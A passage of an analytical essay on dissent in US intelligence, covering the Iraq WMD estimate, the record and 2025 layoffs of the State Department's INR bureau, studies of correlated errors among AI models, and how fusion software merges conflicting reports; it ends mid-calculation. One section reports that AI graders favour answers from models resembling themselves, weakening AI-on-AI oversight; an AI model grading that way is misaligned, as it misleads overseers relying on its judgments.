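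Some of the apparent increase in trucks may have come from greater satellite coverage. The United States more than doubled its imaging of suspected weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and it expanded coverage in the same month that analysts began to notice more trucks. If a tanker is at a depot one day in ten, ten photographs will show it about once and thirty will show it about three times, even if nothing at the depot has changed. Many analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. Additional agencies looking at the same images would have had the same problem unless somebody told them about the change in coverage.

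Curveball's inventions also raised confidence in both the germ weapons claim and the chemical weapons claim, though the two looked separate. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons program. Curveball's account changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

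### How readers lost sight of the dissent

The CIA had understated the dissent on the tubes before the agencies wrote the estimate. In an earlier paper, it named the Army center as the "national experts" who doubted the rocket explanation, but described supporters of that explanation only as "some" in the intelligence agencies. Readers could not tell that these supporters included the government's main experts on centrifuges.

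The classified estimate did name the dissenting agencies, but it ran to more than 90 pages. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) cites administration officials who said that many details of INR's dissent were in a text box far from the main discussion, and that the president would not have read the full document.

The one-page summary for the president included the dissent. Government officials told Waas that Tenet handed it to Bush in early October 2002 and that Bush read it in Tenet's presence. Waas quotes it as saying that most agencies linked the tubes to uranium enrichment, while INR and Energy thought conventional weapons more likely. It identified the agencies that disagreed but did not mention that Iraq already had a rocket made from matching tubes. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, said in July 2003 that nobody had told the president of any doubts about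 the underlying intelligence.

About a week before Congress voted, the CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared it with the parts of the classified text that the government later released, and showed that the CIA had removed the dissents of Energy, INR and the Air Force. The public version instead used phrases such as "most analysts assess," and gave a reason for disagreement in only one case. "Most analysts" suggests that a few individuals had doubts, when whole agencies had rejected the claims.

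The CIA had also deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which turned judgments into statements of fact, and dropped the box listing confidence levels. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the public text left out a few alarming claims as well, including one about genetically engineered germ weapons. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate in a secure room, but press reports later indicated that few did.

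### Would dissent have stopped the war?

A more prominent footnote about the tubes would probably not have changed the president's mind. On 7 October, less than a week after receiving the summary, Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and he cited the tubes without mentioning the disagreement. Waas reports that Bush received another summary in January 2003 in which all the agencies judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States unlikely. Officials kept warning of such an attack, and if a unanimous judgment had so little effect, a dissent would probably not have had more. The case for war could also have survived without the nuclear claim, since no agency disputed the claims about chemical and biological weapons.

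It is harder to say what Congress would have done. The resolution passed by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, so defeating it would have taken 82 changed votes in the House or 28 in the Senate. The disagreement over the tubes alone seems unlikely to have changed that many. But the public version concealed this disagreement, so the votes of legislators who relied on that version don't show how they would have judged it.

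Powell is a better test because he spent days at CIA headquarters in early 2003 trying to remove weak claims from his UN speech. His own department's intelligence bureau had dissented on the tubes, and he told the Security Council that experts disagreed about them. He presented the mobile germ factories without a similar warning. Nobody had told him that CIA officers thought the main source for the factories might be lying.

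## A small agency that dissents: the State Department's intelligence bureau

Powell's own intelligence analysts worked in INR, the smallest of the 18 US intelligence agencies. Ellen McCarthy, a former head of INR, told the defense-information company Janes that the bureau had about 300 people when she left, roughly 200 of them analysts. The CIA doesn't publish its staff numbers, but it had about 21,500 employees according to a budget document that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The Defense Intelligence Agency has reported a workforce of about 16,500. Those two totals include spies, technicians and support staff, so the gap in analysts is smaller, though still very large.

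INR began as the research branch of America's wartime spy service and moved to the State Department in 1945. By 1960 the CIA was paying about half its staff, according to Prados in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*. These employees compiled a reference work on subjects such as port capacities and the price of rice. The CIA's funding had not stopped the bureau from being less alarmed than the CIA about Soviet bombers and missiles, but it gave the CIA an easy way to punish dissent. Roger Hilsman, who became INR's director under President Kennedy, gave up the work and the money so that the bureau could concentrate on advising the secretary of state.

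### Why its mistakes might be different

Abramson, who worked at INR for 20 years, writes in *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency* (2026) that its analysts spend years, often decades, on particular countries, and that no two of them cover the same ground. The Steady State, an advocacy group of former officials critical of the Trump administration, published his essay. A veteran may notice when a foreign leader breaks a habit, but can also become attached to a theory. Allen Whiting, who ran INR's Far East office in the 1960s, said of the Chinese airfields he watched, "These were my hobbyhorses and I rode them." With one analyst per subject, there may be no colleague who knows enough to object.

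The bureau works alongside diplomats, who often know the foreign officials it studies. This closeness can draw the bureau into making policy. Hilsman and his South Vietnam analyst, Louis Sarris, wrote the plan that Kennedy adopted as the strategic hamlet program, which resettled villagers to separate them from the guerrillas. INR was therefore judging its own director's idea when it later criticized how the South Vietnamese government ran the program.

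INR has commissioned opinion polls abroad, but it has no spies, satellites or listening posts, so nobody there has to defend a source they recruited. But the bureau depends on what other agencies choose to share. The CIA, for example, kept its doubts about Curveball from other agencies' analysts. During the Vietnam War, INR's director sat on a small group that oversaw peace contacts, but the group's rules kept the details from his analysts.

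INR's head answers to the secretary of state, so a CIA director cannot order the bureau to drop a judgment. A secretary of state could try, and in 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pressed Dean Rusk to do so. That October, Sarris had analyzed the US military's own reports from South Vietnam. They showed that since July enemy attacks had risen, while defections and captures of prisoners and weapons had fallen, yet the military was reporting progress. McNamara wrote to Rusk that he would drop the matter if Rusk told him it was not State's policy to issue military appraisals without asking the Defense Department.

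Rusk gave that assurance in writing and never enforced it. He wanted a more aggressive policy in Vietnam than INR's reports supported, but he let the reports circulate anyway. The bureau's independence owed a good deal to his restraint. Whiting's access to the White House also depended on individuals. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, circulated Whiting's papers until leaving in early 1966. His successor, Walt Rostow, didn't circulate them. INR had criticized Rostow's plans for escalation.

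### What the 1969 study found

In late 1968 Thomas Hughes, then INR's director, ordered a review of the bureau's judgments on Vietnam since 1961. The government released most of it in 2003. *Intelligence and Vietnam* (Hughes, Prados and Blanton, 2004) reproduces a 1971 *Time* article that said INR had "called the shots perfectly" in almost every case, but the review itself is less flattering.

INR's assessments of the bombing were very good. In February 1965 most agencies expected North Vietnam to make concessions to get relief from American air attacks. INR dissented, arguing that Hanoi would value its gains in the South more than what the bombs destroyed. By June the other agencies agreed.

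INR's record on China is harder to judge. CIA's *SNIE 10-11-65* (1965), a special estimate from September, considered the effect of attacking airfields, power plants and railways around Hanoi and Haiphong. INR's director dissented from the entire estimate in sixteen paragraphs, which took up nearly half of the document. The majority doubted that Hanoi and Beijing had agreed on a plan for Chinese aircraft to fight from Chinese bases, but INR was almost certain that the two governments had coordinated their preparations.

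They had, and China had promised pilots and aircraft. But in July it had apparently told Hanoi that sending aircraft was inappropriate, and it strengthened its anti-aircraft artillery units instead. Whiting and Dorothy Avery, INR's main analyst on North Vietnam, later conceded that they had perhaps gone too far, but they thought they had been wrong for the right reasons. The forecast was never fully tested, because it assumed attacks on all the targets within weeks and President Johnson escalated more slowly, partly out of a fear of China that INR had helped to create.

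Whiting once attended the morning briefing of Admiral Grant Sharp, who commanded the bombing from Honolulu and kept pressing for more of it. The maps did not show the Chinese airfields. Sharp's staff had left out the most secret intelligence because he liked to invite guests whose clearances they did not know. Prados suggests that Sharp may not have known about the airfields either. Everyone in the room saw the same picture, and Whiting noticed the gap only because he had spent months on the subject.

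The bureau made other mistakes. It thought the generals who overthrew South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, in November 1963 had stabilized the situation by the end of the year, but another general ousted them a month later. The National Security Archive's *Thematic Summary*, a chapter of the 1969 study, admits that INR did not foresee the scope or nature of the Tet offensive of early 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across the South. INR also missed a further wave of attacks that August, which other agencies had anticipated.

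### A record with the failures included

| Question | INR's judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China–India border war, 1962 | Predicted the clashes, their resumption and where they would end | Right |
| Progress of the war in South Vietnam, 1963 | Trends were bad; the military disagreed | Right |
| Bombing North Vietnam, 1965 | Hanoi would not yield; dissented | Right |
| Chinese air intervention, 1965 | Likelier than most agencies thought; dissented | It did not happen |
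| Tet, 1968 | Expected a major attack on the US base at Khe Sanh | Wrong, like other agencies |
| Third wave of attacks, August 1968 | Did not expect it | Wrong; other agencies were right |
| Chinese M-11 missile sales to Pakistan, 1990s | Doubted the CIA's finding; dissented | Wrong |
| Iraq's nuclear program, 2002 | Evidence was inadequate; dissented | Right |
| Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, 2002 | Agreed that Iraq had them | Wrong, like other agencies |
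| Ukrainian resistance, 2022 | Would be strong | Right, by press accounts |

INR did worse than other agencies on Chinese aircraft, the August attacks and the M-11 missiles. Those failures count against its accuracy, but they are also evidence of its independence, because an agency that forms its own judgments will sometimes be wrong when the majority is right. Tet and Iraq's chemical weapons are worse signs, because the bureau made the same mistakes as everyone else on both.

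The Ukraine case rests on thin public evidence. Twardy (2022), in *State Department & Intelligence*, quotes a May 2022 CNN report that only one agency, INR, appeared to have predicted how effective Ukrainian resistance would be. Brett Holmgren, who headed the bureau at the time, later said it was not the only dissenter. INR's assessment remains secret, so outsiders cannot see how confident the bureau was or what it based its view on.

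### Why successful dissents are easier to find

After an intelligence failure, people look for someone who disagreed. If the question was yes-or-no and the majority was wrong, every dissenter was right, so a list of dissents compiled this way will make any dissenter look excellent. Beck (2005), a thesis on INR's dissents over Vietnam and Iraq, calls the bureau "the most accurate of the intelligence agencies," but two cases in which it was already known to be right cannot support that claim. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who profiled INR for Vox, gave Federal News Network a "Hall of Fame" of the bureau's successes.

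The Washington Monthly profile is more careful and includes the mistakes about M-11 missiles and Iraq's weapons. It also quotes Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, as saying that INR had the most accurate record of any analytic organization. He may be right, but he had been a senior INR official.

Suppose a bureau dissents 50 times and is right 15 times. Historians revisit nine of those 15 dissents, because the majority's errors had serious consequences, but only three of the 35 mistaken ones. A reader of the histories would conclude that the bureau was right in nine of 12 cases, or 75 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent. The bureau's dissents might still be well worth reading, since each of the 15 correct ones would correct an error in the majority's view. But a policymaker who believed the figure was 75 percent would overrule the majority far too often.

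Nobody has published a full scorecard for INR, which would list every question it judged, including those where it agreed with other agencies, and compare its stated confidence with what happened. The 1969 study comes closest, and Howells and Avery acknowledge its limits in *Introductory Note*. They chose what they considered representative papers from a vast number and left out the daily briefing items. Both had also worked on the subject, and Avery was partly grading her own forecasts. INR's analysts sometimes disagreed with one another in print, so a generous reader can usually find a paper whose forecast proved correct.

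Even what INR argued can be uncertain. In early 1963 it objected to a draft estimate on South Vietnam. The CIA's director ordered a rewrite, and the final version was much too hopeful. Prados writes that INR had found the draft not pessimistic enough, which would make the objection look farsighted. According to the bureau's own study, however, INR objected partly because the draft implied that the war was unwinnable under Diem, whereas INR thought the military could fight it better whatever his failings.

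A good record does not guarantee influence either. Hughes said in 1991 that the disputes of 1964 and 1965 had made readers impatient and "did tend to discredit us in many ways." He said McNamara became disgusted with the process and began asking for his own estimates. Carl Ford, who headed INR before the Iraq war, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that policymakers had heard bad information from the intelligence agencies because the majority view prevailed and dissenting views were ignored.

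### The layoffs of July 2025

By Abramson's count, the State Department fired six INR analysts on 11 July 2025. Five were senior, with an average of 15 years' experience. Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs*, citing the New York Times, reported about 1,350 layoffs across the department and attributed INR's to the merger of two of its offices. It added that the number of analysts lost was unclear and that several who covered Russia and Ukraine remained. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the layoffs as a deliberate step toward a more efficient department, while McCarthy called them "shortsighted."

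Firing six analysts, about 3 percent of the bureau if it still had about 200, can leave whole subjects uncovered when each has only one specialist. According to Abramson, those fired included the only analyst of US-Russian relations, another who had spent nearly 20 years on Russia's dealings with the Middle East, and a third who had just become the only analyst of Ukrainian politics. INR also has no spare staff to reassign during a crisis.

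Abramson resigned soon afterwards. He feared that officials would press analysts to change their conclusions, as the director of national intelligence's office had done over Venezuela, but he does not report that this happened at INR. He is a well-placed witness with a strong view, and his essay is the main public source for the details. SpyTalk's *Does US Intelligence Matter Anymore* repeats his account, so it is not independent confirmation.

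Losses elsewhere in the department may weaken INR too, because part of its advantage comes from the diplomats around it. Tau (2026), in *How State Department cuts of Middle East experts affect U.S.'s handling*, reports that, by a former employee's count, more than 80 people had left the department's Middle East bureau. The department denied that staff cuts had harmed its response to the war in Iran.

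INR still contributes to national estimates and can still dissent, though the council that records those dissents has itself lost many people. In March 2026 INR's main reader, Secretary of State Rubio, was also the president's national security adviser. His dual role could get a warning from INR to the White House faster than Whiting's papers ever got there, but it also means that the official who protects the bureau's independence coordinates the policies it may contradict.

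The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources* contains a 2026 nominee's written answers about how to run the bureau. The nominee, a former bureau analyst who had advised the vice president on Asia, called protecting its independence a core responsibility and favored "clearly delineated dissenting views." These commitments are sensible, but a nominee would be unlikely to say anything else. The committee's question is more informative, because in it the committee said the department had not answered requests about how the reorganization and layoffs had affected the bureau. The nominee promised to brief the senators. There is no public count of the bureau's current analysts.

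### What AI might change

Nobody has published a test of AI in a bureau like INR, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how the bureau has worked without it. In the 1960s the CIA had teams studying how many North Vietnamese troops were moving south, while INR had one or two people, who could do little more than look for inconsistencies in other agencies' reports. Software that translates, sorts and cross-checks thousands of reports would help a bureau with so few analysts more than it would help the CIA. With such software, Sarris could have repeated his comparison of the military's figures every week.

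This assumes that the bureau can get the reports, since an AI tool cannot search files that INR is not allowed to open. The nominee told the senators that computer systems and secrecy compartments had long made access difficult, and that INR felt these problems acutely.

The same software could also make INR's judgments more like everyone else's. Much of the bureau's value comes from reading other agencies' reports differently, and its analysts may do less of that if they start from the summaries of a shared tool such as Osiris. A summary of the military's 1963 reports would probably have repeated their claim of progress. Sarris found the opposite because he had his own question and went to the underlying numbers. AI seems less likely to erode dissent if it answers analysts' questions than if it drafts an answer before they have thought about the problem themselves.

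The vacancies make this more pressing. A manager who has lost the only specialist on Ukraine could ask an AI system to cover the subject. It would probably write a competent paper from the reports every agency shares, and reach conclusions close to the majority view. Senior officials can allow for a vacancy they know about, but they would take this paper as INR's judgment and count it as a second opinion.

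## How often different AI models make the same mistake

A second AI system is a poor check on the first if both get the same questions wrong. Software engineers have faced the same problem. In the 1970s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the finished programs vote on each answer. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

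The programmers had not copied one another. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the overlap to similar readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and similar habits of reasoning. When Les Hatton later repeated part of the experiment, he did not find that the programs failed independently either, but he showed that several programs could still be more reliable than one.

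### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two AI models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. In the first dataset, which had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the two models chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

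Some agreement beyond chance is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would attract people too. But the rate at which two models shared a wrong answer also rose with their accuracy, even when they came from different companies.

Kim's measure leaves out how often two models err on the same question in the first place. Counting agreement would not show this, because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an earlier measure that corrects for this:

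similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If those two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigned to each option. They too found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

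Shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who plans to have one AI grade another's work. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model from Meta only 67 percent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer itself.

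### Forecasts, estimates and grades

Intelligence questions seldom come with a list of options, so forecasting is a closer comparison. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three companies' models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models were worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro's paper gives 1.3, which is the value the formula approaches as more such models are added.) The correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

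Some of that correlation comes from unavoidable errors. If two forecasters give every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors correlate perfectly, even though neither has misjudged anything. The 0.77 figure therefore overstates how much bad judgment the models shared. They clearly shared some, because all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

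Copies of a single model offer even less variety. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model trade in a simulated market, where the price of an answer served as the group's estimate of the probability that it was true. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy working alone. Markets with forty copies did no better. The errors of different small models correlated at 0.40, and ten forecasters with that correlation would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

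*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a test of much newer models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, and their errors correlated at 0.56. These figures imply that when one model erred, each of the others made the same error about six times in ten. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than one time in ten.

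*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, much like the agencies' estimates of a country's missiles in the earlier example. Different models' errors correlated at 0.59.

| Study | Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 companies' models | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
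| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one small model | Picking the true answer of two | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers, at the correlation between different small models | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 3 companies' models from 2026 | Picking the better answer of two | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 5 small models, each with two sets of instructions | Picking the better answer of two | 0.21 | 3.5 |

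### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models do not show how often a whole group fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, depending on how often the third model is wrong when the other two both are.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the problems that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed 17 of the 330 mathematics problems. This rate of 5.2 percent is more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of AI models. With only 17 cases the ratio is uncertain, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. Still, neither voting nor choosing the best model for each problem can produce a right answer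 when every model is wrong.

The format of the questions also mattered. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of them. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck, but an analyst asking what a foreign army intends has no list of options to offer.

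### Why good models err together

One likely cause is shared training text, since the companies all train their models on large parts of the public internet. If many websites repeat a false claim, every model may learn it, and the models' agreement is then a form of circular reporting that began in training.

Different models may also make the same mistakes because they are tuned in similar ways. Developers usually tune a model by training it toward answers that people or other models have preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same open model before and after such training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a slight decrease instead. After three small models were tuned with a related method, the average correlation among the resulting graders fell from 0.17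 to 0.15. The two results may both be right, because the first experiment compared copies of one model, while the second mostly compared different models. Tuning may therefore make a model more repetitive without making it more like other models.

As models improve, their errors can also become more correlated, because better models converge on the same correct reasoning and make fewer errors of their own. Suppose that every model gets the same one question in twenty wrong, and that the models err independently on the rest. Weak models that get a quarter of the other questions wrong are right 71 percent of the time overall, and their errors correlate at 0.13. Strong models that get 3 percent of the other questions wrong are right 92 percent of the time overall, and their errors correlate at 0.62. The correlation is higher even though any two strong models are both wrong on only 5 percent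 of questions, compared with 11 percent for any two weak ones.

Models can therefore have a higher correlation and still share fewer mistakes, but comparing them exposes a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. In this example, a second weak model contradicts 62 percent of the first one's errors, while a second strong model contradicts only 35 percent.

The real graders partly fit this pattern. The small models' errors correlated with one another at about 0.2, and those of the three strongest at 0.56, close to the invented figures. But if the same things had misled all the graders, the errors of strong and weak graders would also have correlated, at about 0.28 in the example. The measured figure was 0.07, so the strong models seem to have blind spots of their own. Adjusting for how hard the small models had found each question made almost no difference to the correlation among the strong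 ones on the researchers' main test.

### Company names as a guide to diversity

Using several AI vendors, as the CIA wants to, would improve its judgment more if different companies' models made different mistakes. The evidence suggests that they do, but only slightly. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, strong models from different companies correlated at 0.42 and three of Google's Gemini models at 0.40. The study of rough estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

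In Kim's data, models from the same company had a rate of identical wrong answers 7 percentage points higher on one leaderboard and 2 points higher on the other. On the second leaderboard, the rate was more than 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. A customer who had bought both as a safeguard would have gained little from the second.

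In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, tested combinations of forecasting models on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, though they come from three different developers. Leaving either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro out of the best combination lowered its score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by 1.7, though it had only the third-best score on its own. Grok 4 was valuable because it differed from the others, like the outsider among the sixteen agencies. The researchers compared the models' forecasts, not their errors, and gave every model the same research to read, which probably made the forecasts more alike.

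In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) draw on work by Kim's and Goel's groups to argue that a provider's name is a weak proxy for real diversity. To find a better one, they collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. They then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. After accounting for chance, the pairs whose writing differed most had about half as much shared error as the most similar pairs. The link was modest, but a buyer could use it without knowing how a company had built its model.

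### What counts as too much agreement

Two models can have correlated errors without having anything in common. Suppose each model answers 95 percent of the questions correctly on the easy half of a test and 55 percent on the hard half. Even if the models err independently within each half, their errors over the whole test correlate at 0.21, because both do worse on the hard half.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan raised this objection to the work of Kim and Goel in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). Nikhil Garg had also worked on Kim's study. Monoculture means that many judgments come from the same model, data or method and so tend to fail together. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent monoculture on the smaller leaderboard disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

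However, the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model missed counted as hard, even if the models missed it because of a shared blind spot. The correlation vanished when they looked only at OpenAI's models and returned as they added other companies' models for comparison. On the larger leaderboard, which included many models from outside the big companies, they found clusters that seemed to follow the models' origins rather than their skills, and concluded that some monoculture exists there.

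Three models that make the same mistake mislead a commander just as badly whether the question was hard or they share a blind spot, but the cause affects what he should do next. If the question is hard for everyone, a fourth adviser is unlikely to help, but if the models share a blind spot, a human analyst might see what they missed. Spiro's results suggest that human forecasters could have helped, since the Metaculus community's squared error was about half that of the best model. But the community could follow the news while forecasting, whereas the models had only the question, some background text and whatever they had learned in training.

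Correlations also change with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on how far they deviated from a standard across 62 tasks. Eight deviated in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12. Earlier versions of those two had correlated at 0.74 in Spiro's forecasts. The studies measured different things, but an agency could not safely assume that models that differ on one kind of work will differ on another.

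Several of these studies used older models, including GPT-4o and the Llama model in the market experiment, both from 2024. But the three models from 2026 still had a correlation of 0.56, so the problem seems to persist in newer models. None of the tests used secret reports or an adversary trying to deceive the models.

Human errors correlate too, as they did on Iraq's chemical weapons. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make ten of them equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3 independent judges. Ten models with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to 1.7. That comparison favors people, but the human range comes from other research and may not include the coin-toss effect to the same degree. Agencies that read the same cables could also have more closely correlated errors than strangers on a website.

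Correlated models can still be accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The experiment had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a large difference. Still, even a group with few independent judges can do well if each judge is good.

### Whether people who share a model come to agree

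An office whose analysts all use the same model could also lose some of the variety in its analysts' own judgments. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, comparing the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. On average the crowd had moved toward the answers that AI models would later give, but its movement toward what eventually happened explained nearly all of that shift. The remaining movement was about 0.2 points for every 10 points that separated the crowd from the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

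The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, and Spiro estimates that a good test would need about 500 such questions. Some of the second forecasts were also made barely two months after ChatGPT's launch, before the models Spiro used for comparison existed. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and may be slow to defer to software. The result is therefore weak evidence about analysts who have an AI assistant in every program they use.

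Spiro also compared the errors of people and models by subject. Before ChatGPT appeared, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of the same kinds of event that the models later did. On technology questions, both put the chance of a yes about 25 points too high. The two patterns of error correlated at 0.87 across five subjects, although five subjects are too few to rule out coincidence. If the pattern is real, the models probably learned it from what people had written. An analyst who had never used AI would then share some of its biases, so a model's agreement with her would be weaker confirmation than it seemed.

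Experiments on writing give more direct evidence that a shared tool makes people's work more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes two such experiments. In one, ChatGPT helped people write more creative stories individually but made the stories less varied as a group. The other found a similar loss of variety in collaborative writing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may pull many writers toward similar ideas. Because a story has no correct answer, these experiments do not show whether people who share a model also share its mistakes.

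The "opinion leader" model from the jury literature gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose ten analysts each adopt an AI's answer on half of their questions and otherwise judge independently, and that the AI is as accurate as they are. If all ten use the same AI, their errors correlate at 0.25 and the group is equivalent to 3.1 independent judges. If each uses a different AI, and the AIs' errors correlate at 0.56, the analysts' errors correlate at 0.14 and the group is equivalent to 4.4 independent judges. An AI more accurate than the analysts would improve their individual answers, but their agreement would still be weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who had worked alone.

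## How fusion software turns disagreement into one answer

Ten analysts who consult the same AI still write ten assessments, which a reader can compare. Fusion software gives its users one answer, so they see a disagreement in the evidence only if every processing step preserves it.

Suppose a naval commander wants to know whether a warehouse near a foreign port holds anti-ship missiles. About one in five such warehouses does. An agent, an allied intelligence service and a local news site each report missile crates there. A satellite analyst who has studied the delivery trucks thinks the crates contain refrigeration units. The software has to turn these four reports into something it can show on a map.

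Press accounts of Maven describe its inputs and what its users see, but very little of the processing in between. The steps below are therefore based on public engineering research, and real military systems may combine or reorder them.

| Step | What the software does | What is public about real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Turns reports and sensor data into standard records | Maven's types of input; its record format is an inference |
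| Matching | Decides which records concern the same person or object | An inference for Maven |
| Combining | Calculates one estimate from several | An inference for Maven |
| Threshold | Drops whatever scores too low | The NSA uses software to sort intercepts; the rest is an inference |
| Summary | Puts the result into prose | The CIA's Osiris summarizes open sources |
| Display | Shows the result on a shared map | Maven does this |

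### Records and matches

At intake, the software fits each report to its data schema, the list of fields in a record and the values each field accepts. Suppose an agent writes that crates in a warehouse could hold missiles, though refrigeration units would also fit. The record has fields for place, date, object and confidence, so it reads "warehouse, 3 May, missiles, medium." It omits the agent's second explanation because the schema has no field for it.

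The schema also limits what users can search for later. If the database allows only one entry for a building's contents, users can search for every warehouse that may hold missiles, but not for every warehouse where two sources disagree about the contents.

Even a system designed to preserve disagreement can lose objections that don't fit its categories. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reduce film reviews to opinions on seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and visuals. Music was not one of them, so if a critic loved a film but hated its music, the system would drop the complaint. The researchers chose the aspects by analyzing what the reviews discussed, which is reasonable, but it makes unusual objections the most likely to disappear.

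Written reports lose disagreement too. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, in The Cipher Brief, points out that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered usually don't accompany the finished document, and proposes that analysts record them as structured data while they work. A schema with fields for them could therefore preserve more disagreement than prose does. Without such fields, a user can recover the agent's second explanation only if the software kept a link to the original report and the user has a reason to open it.

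Matching can separate a dissent from the report it disputes. Suppose the satellite analyst's note gives the coordinates of the loading yard, 200 meters from the address in the agent's report. If the software treats these as two sites, it attaches the refrigeration theory to a different map symbol, and the missile report looks uncontested. The opposite mistake is to merge two real warehouses, one with missiles and one with refrigeration units. Two correct reports then look like a dispute about one building, and the next step will calculate a compromise between them. As with the hijacker's surname, a user can undo either mistake if the software has stored the match separately from the original records.

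### One witness counted three times

The software next combines the reports into one estimate. The odds that the warehouse holds missiles start at 1 to 4, or 20 percent. Suppose each report of missile crates is four times as likely if the missiles are there as if they are not. If the three reports are independent, the odds grow fourfold three times:

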